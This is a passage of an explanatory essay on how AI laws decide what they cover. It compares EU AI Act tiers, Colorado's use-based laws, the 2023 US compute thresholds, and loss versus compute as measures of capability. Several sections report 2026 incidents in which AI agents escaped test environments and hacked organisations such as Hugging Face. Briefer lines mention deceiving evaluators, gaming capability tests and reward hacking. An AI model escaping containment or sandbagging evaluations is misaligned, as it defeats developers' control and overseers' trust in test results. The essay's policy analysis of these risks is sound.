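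The chatbot's provider, by contrast, owes both levels of duty for the model but only light duties for the chatbot itself, because it has no listed use. If an employer turned the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the use-based rules would apply. The employer would then take on the duties of a provider, as the Act requires of anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

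The hard case is a distilled model that performs as well as the leading models because it learned from the outputs of a much larger parent, whose training compute the developer may leave out of the total. Under the wording of Article 51, it belongs in the upper level because the legal test is capability. But in practice nothing brings it to the Commission's attention, because the Commission's guidelines don't require a provider to notify it on the basis of high benchmark scores unless the Commission first adopts further rules on how to measure capability. The model is in roughly the same position as the herbicide-tolerant bluegrass, which officials could have regulated only if they had found their own reason to think it was a pest. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, can at least run its own tests on a model once it is on sale.

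### Enforcement from August 2026, and the postponed duties

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

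The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on the same day in 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the part of the Act that legislators designed first will apply last. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A list of uses is easy to write, but somebody must then decide what good data or adequate oversight means for each use.

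The delay also exempts more systems, at least temporarily, because the new requirements don't immediately apply to those already on sale. A company that first sells its CV-screening tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. As with the exemption for older mutagenesis methods, two identical products can be regulated differently because of a date.

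The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one. It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise the chatbot if its maker also trained the model, while a national authority would normally supervise the screening tool.

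### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same amendment banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and combines several triggers. People who use AI systems break it if they use one for the purpose of making such material, but not if a system produces some by accident.

Providers are liable in two situations. The first is based on use and covers systems intended for making this material. The second covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which this material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This is close to a capability-based trigger, because it depends on what the product does when somebody tries to misuse it, whatever the company intended. But capability alone does not make a provider liable. The European Parliament and Council state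 that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and a photorealistic image generator with effective filters remains legal.

Safeguards thus count under the ban, although they cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk tier. This difference makes sense. The Commission checks whether the safeguards of models in that tier work, and a company should not be able to avoid the check by promising that it would pass. A ban on the bare capability, by contrast, would remove many lawful image tools outright. But taking safeguards into account makes the rule vaguer. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them, which a provider can judge much less easily than whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP.

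### Agents that escape from a test

All the duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Whether the Act covers such incidents depends on two exclusions in Article 2. The first excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this exclusion narrow, and a company preparing a commercial product could hardly rely on it. Most of the dispute is about the second, which excludes any research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market or into service.

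In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank CEP, argues that the OpenAI case probably falls into a gap. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market, but this model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

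There are several replies, some stronger than others. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is certainly operating in such conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. Another reply is that a model with systemic risk gets no exemption merely because its developer uses it only in-house, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates. This would matter if employees were already using the model for their ordinary work, but not if they were only testing it.

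The Commission's best argument comes from its own guidelines, in which it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. It expects the provider to assess risks throughout the model's life, which begins when that run starts. If the escaped model shared a pre-training run with one already on the market, it was arguably a version of that model, and the duty to assess and reduce its risks already applied. If it came from a new run, Küsters's reading looks stronger. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice might find that they cannot override an express exclusion for testing.

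EU biotechnology law avoids this problem by having separate rules for the laboratory. A 2009 directive on the contained use of modified microorganisms requires whoever runs the work to report an accident to the authorities immediately, even if no one plans to sell the organism. The AI Act has no equivalent. Its market trigger can also cover people legislators meant to exempt. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models with a paper, on platforms such as GitHub, may be liable under the Act.

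The Commission has begun to test how far its powers extend. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the providers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

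Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

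## Colorado's law on decisions about people, and the case for regulating uses alone

In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, the first broad AI statute in any American state. It covers only a list of uses. The EU's law also began as a list of uses, but the EU then added duties for general-purpose models.

### The 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "consequential decisions", meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets a service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms. It covered eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. These overlap heavily with the EU's Annex III. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. An output was a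 substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the result.

The law applied regardless of a system's size or technique. It defined AI in much the same broad terms as the EU's law, and it covered a small statistical model that scored tenants but not a frontier model that wrote advertisements. Legislators exempted some familiar tools, including spreadsheets and calculators, unless a tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

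The law divided duties between developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, the businesses that use it. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. Developers also had to give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and testing, and tell the state attorney general within 90 days of learning that the system had probably caused discrimination.

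Deployers had more duties. They had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment for each system, repeating the assessment every year and after any substantial modification. They had to tell people before using AI in a decision about them. Anyone who was turned down was entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They still had to take reasonable care and give the notices.

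### Repeal before the start date

No business ever had to comply with the law. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis and the technology industry feared it would inhibit innovation and had wanted changes since the day he signed it. In March 2026 Polis published a replacement framework that dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans in favour of transparency notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

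On 9 April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, and on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed.

Senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May after it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Colorado House Democrats said the bill followed many recommendations of a task force that the governor had asked to balance business and consumer interests. One supporter, quoted in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, said the bill protected consumers while "not being onerous"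 on developers or the businesses that use AI.

The repeal is evidence that the 2024 duties were politically hard to sustain. It can't show whether they would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost, since nobody tried them.

### The same trigger with lighter duties

Whether the new law applies still depends on how a technology is used. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in seven of the original eight areas, leaving out legal services. It is broader than the old law in that it covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person, so even a simple points formula with no AI could qualify. But the output must now "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and actually affect the outcome. Under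 the 2024 law, it only had to be capable of affecting the outcome.

The larger change is to what the law requires. The replacement omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Deployers must still give notice. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the same month, Canada similarly kept its broad trigger for herbicide-tolerant crops but reduced what breeders had to do.

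The law's coverage also still depends partly on technique. It exempts spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models. Two landlords could apply the same scoring rule to the same tenants, and the one whose spreadsheet had a built-in language model would lose that exemption.

The hardest cases will be about whether an AI system materially influenced a decision. Suppose a recruiter receives an AI ranking of 200 applicants but says she reads every CV. The ranking's influence depends on how she works, which an outsider can't easily see. The attorney general must adopt some of the rules for applying the law by the day it takes effect, and published a draft on 11 August 2026. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that the draft contains detailed standards for material influence and extends duties to developers in the middle of the supply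 chain.

Business and consumer groups both objected to the draft rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and offered only a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

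### One model in a bank and a hospital

The table gives the main duties a Colorado bank and a Colorado hospital would have from January 2027 if they licensed the same language model and each built several tools on it.

| Task | Main duties of the bank or hospital |
|---|---|
| Bank scores loan applications | Notice beforehand; after a refusal, an explanation, correction of data and human review |
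| Bank checks transactions for fraud | None |
| Hospital ranks patients by urgency | General notice that it uses advanced technologies |
| Hospital decides who gets discounted care | Explanation, with information on correcting data and requesting review |
| Hospital ranks applicants for nursing jobs | Same as for the bank's loans |
| Either drafts routine letters for staff to check | None |

A compute threshold or a capability test would give the same result in every row, because the model is the same. The use rule separates the tasks by what can go wrong for the person affected. If the bank refuses a loan because the model misread an applicant's income, an explanation lets her find the error and a human reviewer can correct it, a procedure nobody needs for a routine letter. Like the EU's list, the rule would still apply if the bank replaced the language model with a ten-variable formula.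 It places the duty on the bank, which has the records of whom it refused.

The law also avoids some duplication. Federal law already requires lenders to explain a refusal of credit, and the state law lets them use a single notice if it meets both sets of requirements.

Such accommodations can leave a dangerous task lightly regulated because of the legal status of the organisation performing it, as happens with the hospital. Ranking patients by urgency may be the most dangerous task in the table, yet it carries one of the lightest duties. Legislators exempted most decisions by organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, though not those about employment or financial assistance. HIPAA protects medical records but doesn't require anyone to check whether a model puts the right patient first. Malpractice law and medical device regulation may fill part of the gap.

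### The case for leaving models alone

Some people would make Colorado's approach the general rule and have no law on models at all. The title of a February 2026 IEEE Spectrum article states their position: *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Their best argument is that harm depends on context, as in the example of the bank and the hospital. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) adds that a regulator who relied on testing models would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool the model might use and every setting. Some of those tools won't exist at the time of the test. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead, and compares this with how the law governs driving and medical practice.

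Developers also lose control of a model once they publish its weights (its parameters), because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and modify the copy. A law on developers binds only companies within its jurisdiction, and users elsewhere can download a comparable model that somebody else released. Regulators have more control over a hospital or a bank, because they can inspect its premises and records and revoke its licence. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argues that a model's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a web browser or word processor cannot. He expects that if the law made developers liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams would build general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate applications in high-risk areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

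Advocates also point out that much of the necessary law already exists. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, which Congress wrote before algorithms were common in medicine and which still governs how AI tools handle patient data. The venture capital firm a16z compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write separate rules for making hammers. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from the policy it recommends, but its point about duplication is fair, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a language model.

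### Whether a model is speech

In the United States, the First Amendment provides another argument for regulating uses alone. Courts have treated computer code as protected speech, so a law that restricts publishing a model may be harder to defend than one that restricts using it to reject tenants. The main precedents concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

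Governments can still regulate code that counts as protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Model weights may also deserve less protection than source code, since people can read source code to learn how a program works but can't read billions of weights that way. Many rules on frontier models differ from the licensing scheme in *Bernstein* because they require testing, security or reporting without forbidding publication, though they may raise other First Amendment questions, especially about compelled disclosure.

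The lawsuit in Colorado weakens the argument further, because it shows that a legislature can't count on avoiding constitutional litigation by regulating uses. xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law under the First Amendment even though the law is based on use. According to Bloomberg Government, xAI and the Justice Department argued that it forced developers to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" into their products. In its own announcement, the Justice Department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, objecting that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting tools designed to increase diversity.

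### Many businesses, and little access to the model

Rules on uses can apply to a great many businesses. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, co-author of the entity-based proposal, highlights another writer's thesis that regulating by "use" or "risk" may sound friendlier to markets but often results in a "far broader regulatory scope". Suppose 2,000 employers use one hiring tool built on one company's model, and 1,500 of them qualify for the small-business relief in Colorado's 2024 law. A rule on the model would have bound one company. The Colorado law would have required all 2,000 employers to give applicants notices, and the 500 without relief to each complete an impact assessment every year.

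This is a strong objection to heavy duties on deployers, but a weaker objection to rules triggered by use. If hiring bias arises from how each employer sets up and relies on the tool, a rule for the model's developer won't reveal it, but 500 assessments might. The total cost depends on how many businesses are covered and how much work each must do, and in 2026 Colorado mainly reduced the work.

Many of these businesses also can't examine the model they are responsible for. They typically use it through an API, a connection that lets them send inputs and receive outputs while the model stays on its developer's computers. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, outsiders then can't remove parts of the model or alter it freely to see how it behaves, and charges based on the amount of data discourage extensive testing. These limits matter less for detecting discrimination than for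 finding hidden faults. The bank can compare refusal rates between groups without knowing how the model works internally, but it is unlikely to discover that the model behaves badly in rare circumstances that the bank's tests never produced. If the hospital's tools share that fault, each institution has to find it separately.

Both Colorado laws made developers supply documentation, but the requirement may not cover the company that trained the model. Under the 2026 law, a developer must supply documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed its system for consequential decisions. The law excludes a general chatbot if nobody intends or markets it for such decisions and its terms of use prohibit them. This exclusion is reasonable towards a company whose customers ignore its terms, but it leaves those customers responsible for a model they may know very little about.

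### Harm without a regulated use

A rule on uses takes effect when someone puts a system to a listed use, but some harm can happen before then. Like the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law exempted research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 law does not count a company as a developer if it builds a system only for internal purposes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026 were not making decisions about loans or job applications, so neither Colorado law would cover them. Existing law may not fill this gap, because computer-crime statutes usually depend on a person's intent, and such a break-in can happen without anyone at the developer intending it.

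The hammer comparison also fails for the most dangerous capabilities. Legislators regulate how companies make and sell explosives because punishing a bomber afterwards is not enough. The ease of copying weights supports this objection as much as it supports regulating uses. If a published model can help somebody build a weapon, regulating its use later won't bring back the copies, so the last good opportunity to check it is before release.

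Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore argue that rules on uses, like rules on models, may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. But they don't present their entity-based proposal as the only way to regulate AI, and they leave open how to govern narrow systems built for specific tasks. The bank's ten-variable formula is one such system, and neither a compute threshold nor a rule for companies that spend a billion dollars on AI would apply to it.

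## The 2023 US executive order, and whether training compute still tracks capability

On 30 October 2023, about six months before Colorado passed its law on uses, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first major AI rule triggered by training compute. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report to the government.

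### What companies had to report

The order defined its target by capability. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" was a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards.

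Nobody can check such a definition before training. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim ones. These covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster of chips in one data centre, joined by fast networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

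A developer had to report its current and planned training, how it protected the training run and the finished weights from theft, and who held the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. It did not need permission to train or release a model.

At its theoretical peak, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. At 40% of peak, it would take about a month. Such a cluster would contain roughly 320,000 chips if built from Nvidia A100s, which Heim and Koessler use as an example.

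The order's general threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that reached it. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time for a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, ten times as much as for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, as Caputo notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). It had lasted less than fifteen months, so there is little evidence of what the reports achieved. California later adopted the order's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models.

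### A lower line for biology

The biological threshold combined a measure of the training process (the number of operations) with a sign of how people will use the model (the type of data). The drafters evidently thought a model specialised in biological sequences could be worth watching at a thousandth of the compute of a general one.

A chatbot that had read every biology textbook would still come under the general threshold, because textbooks would be a small part of its training data. The order gave no percentage for how much of the data had to be biological. Its lower line also fitted awkwardly with its own definition. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens of sequence data, takes

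6 × (5 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is enough to cross the line, but the model has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover them would cover very many developers. There was also little research on whether extra compute makes such tools more capable, and data quality seemed to matter much more than it does for general models. Heim and Koessler found a threshold more plausible for language models trained on biological sequences, though evidence on those models was limited too.

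Treasury Department rules on American investment in Chinese AI companies, which took effect in January 2025, also set a lower threshold for biological data. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*, the rules prohibit certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are primarily biological. The biological threshold is a tenth of the general one, whereas the executive order set it at a thousandth. The difference suggests that neither ratio has much scientific basis.

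### The case for counting operations, and two warnings

Developers can estimate compute before training, and cloud companies can check it. Heim and Koessler add that compute correlates with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. They also say that a threshold is hard to evade. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model. A capability test is easier to game, because a developer can make a model do badly on the test while keeping it just as useful to customers. Results can also change with small differences in the wording of a question, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

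Without a compute threshold to filter models, every model would have to be tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article from late 2024, argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no danger, and that start-ups would suffer most. It proposes setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

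Both sources recommend using compute only as a first filter, though Heim and Koessler say it can also justify some precautions, such as better security. They add that the developer should be able to drop these precautions if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for. Their reply answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure, but not the warning about obsolescence, because an outdated threshold misses dangerous models. To address obsolescence, they wanted regulators to re-examine the threshold at least every couple of months, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

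Caputo made the warning more specific in January 2025, arguing that nearly every frontier rule was based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from ever larger pre-training runs. But companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and they might be running short of text. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used around 15 trillion. Developers were turning to "reasoning" methods instead. If progress continued this way, he expected more companies to reach the frontier and compute thresholds to miss the source of new capabilities.

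### From compute to loss

Gains in what researchers call algorithmic efficiency weaken the connection between compute and loss (prediction error). With cleaner data, a better architecture or a better training method, a developer reaches the same performance with fewer operations.

One common improvement is the mixture-of-experts architecture, which divides a model's parameters into groups and uses only some of them for each token. In the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters in use. A dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, trained on as many tokens but using 40 billion parameters at a time, takes 3.6 × 10^24, which is well below the threshold, though it may not quite match the dense model's performance. Rosenthal-Larrea and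 Finn also cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind architecture that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens.

Distillation also saves compute, and the 2023 order did not say whether to add the parent model's training compute to the small model's total.

The effect on a fixed threshold depends on how quickly such savings accumulate. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every h months. After t months, a capability that originally took 10^26 FLOP takes

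10^26 × 2^(−t/h) FLOP.

The table applies this to two assumed rates. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million, on the assumption that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a trend they cite from a 2023 study.

| Assumed halving time | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Cost of chip time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 53 months | About $5.5 million |
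| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 27 months | About $1.1 million |

A regulator could keep up with the slower rate by revising the compute threshold every year or two. At the faster rate, the compute needed to train a model as capable as those the order was meant to cover would fall below even the EU's threshold in little more than two years, and a small company could afford to train one.

Applying a single rate of efficiency improvement to all developers probably exaggerates the danger from small ones. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The gains a leading company measures on its own models may therefore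 be smaller for a company with a tenth of the chips.

### From loss to capability

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, such as programming tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on this stage (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's.

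The table gives some of those figures as listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. Lower loss is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
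|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly the best loss of the four OpenAI models, which suggests a much larger pre-training effort, yet o3 was more capable. A limit based on pre-training would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

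In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they thought these improvements were unlikely to let a model overtake others that had far more pre-training.

The Transformer article suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as the EU now does. This helps, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pre-training. The combined total is therefore a weaker guide to a model's capability than total compute was when nearly all of it went into pre-training.

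No count of training operations includes what happens when people use the model. A reasoning model can write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can run many copies at once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A thousand copies that each write a million tokens use

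1,000 × 10^6 × 2 × (70 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP,

a million times as much. That is still only about one part in 45,000 of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP it takes to train such a model on 15 trillion tokens. A user can therefore buy a large increase in effort on a hard problem for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes older models, which improve with more compute per task only up to the amount they had in training, from newer ones, which keep improving beyond it. He argues that this continued improvement makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate. A tester with a small budget may not see what a user with a thousand times as much can get from the same model. The problem therefore affects triggers based on capability as well as those based on compute.

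Data covering many developers fit this account. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose index Anthropic adapted, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

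### Claude models below the line

The most direct evidence about the 10^26 threshold is a statement that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made on 4 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less.

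The earlier trend implied otherwise. A developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP in July 2024 would have reached 1.6 × 10^26 by July 2026 if that figure had grown fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pre-training loss. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not slow its own research.

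McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions his later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the 10^26 threshold. If they are, the threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest models and miss only those somewhat behind them.

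It is also unclear how Anthropic counts training compute, for example whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a parent model. This could matter for a model just below 10^26 operations, but it matters less for models well below that.

The disclosure supports the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic has argued for since June 2026, and it makes Anthropic's engineers look good. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is unusually efficient, and he acknowledged that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively.

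Most people, including McCandlish, cannot see how much compute his rivals use for training, because the leading companies usually keep those figures secret. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler, drawing on Epoch AI's database, could name only one model available in the EU that had officially passed 10^25 operations, Inflection-2, and a few others that outsiders estimated had done so, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. McCandlish's statement therefore establishes that a model can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, but not how many companies have such models.

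Caputo was therefore right that compute thresholds would stop tracking capability, but only partly right about why, because pre-training did not stall. Model loss at Anthropic fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in late 2026, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model. The evaluation organisation METR found that loss at OpenAI had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, though improvement in capability scores had not accelerated as much. Pre-training remained an important source of progress, but the number of operations became a poor measure of a developer's progress.

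### Replacing or moving the number

Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Loss reflects algorithmic improvements that a count of operations does not, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning and is easy to distort. A developer could adjust the end of a training run to make the measured loss look worse without harming the finished product. A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that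 developers might similarly avoid compute thresholds by stopping training just short of the line or choosing an architecture because it keeps the count low. Outsiders can at least check compute from the chips and electricity used.

A simpler remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that this would keep the threshold matched to a fixed level of capability, but as chips become cheaper it would also cover more small companies and universities, which are least able to handle the paperwork. They also saw reasons to raise the threshold, because society may learn to cope with a given capability, or tests may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. The right threshold also depends on the duties it triggers, since many more developers could tolerate a short notification at 10^25 operations than a full programme of safety testing.

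Compute still matters to AI companies. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it, even when no single model's total is very large. The 2023 order's requirement to report large clusters may therefore have held up better than its threshold for models. A company that trains ten frontier models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP each stays below the 10^26 threshold for every model, but it still needs many chips.

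## California's frontier laws and the 2026 incident they did not cover

California State Senator Scott Wiener borrowed the federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations for two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. The bills differed mainly in what they required of the companies that made the models, and much less in which models they covered.

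### The vetoed bill

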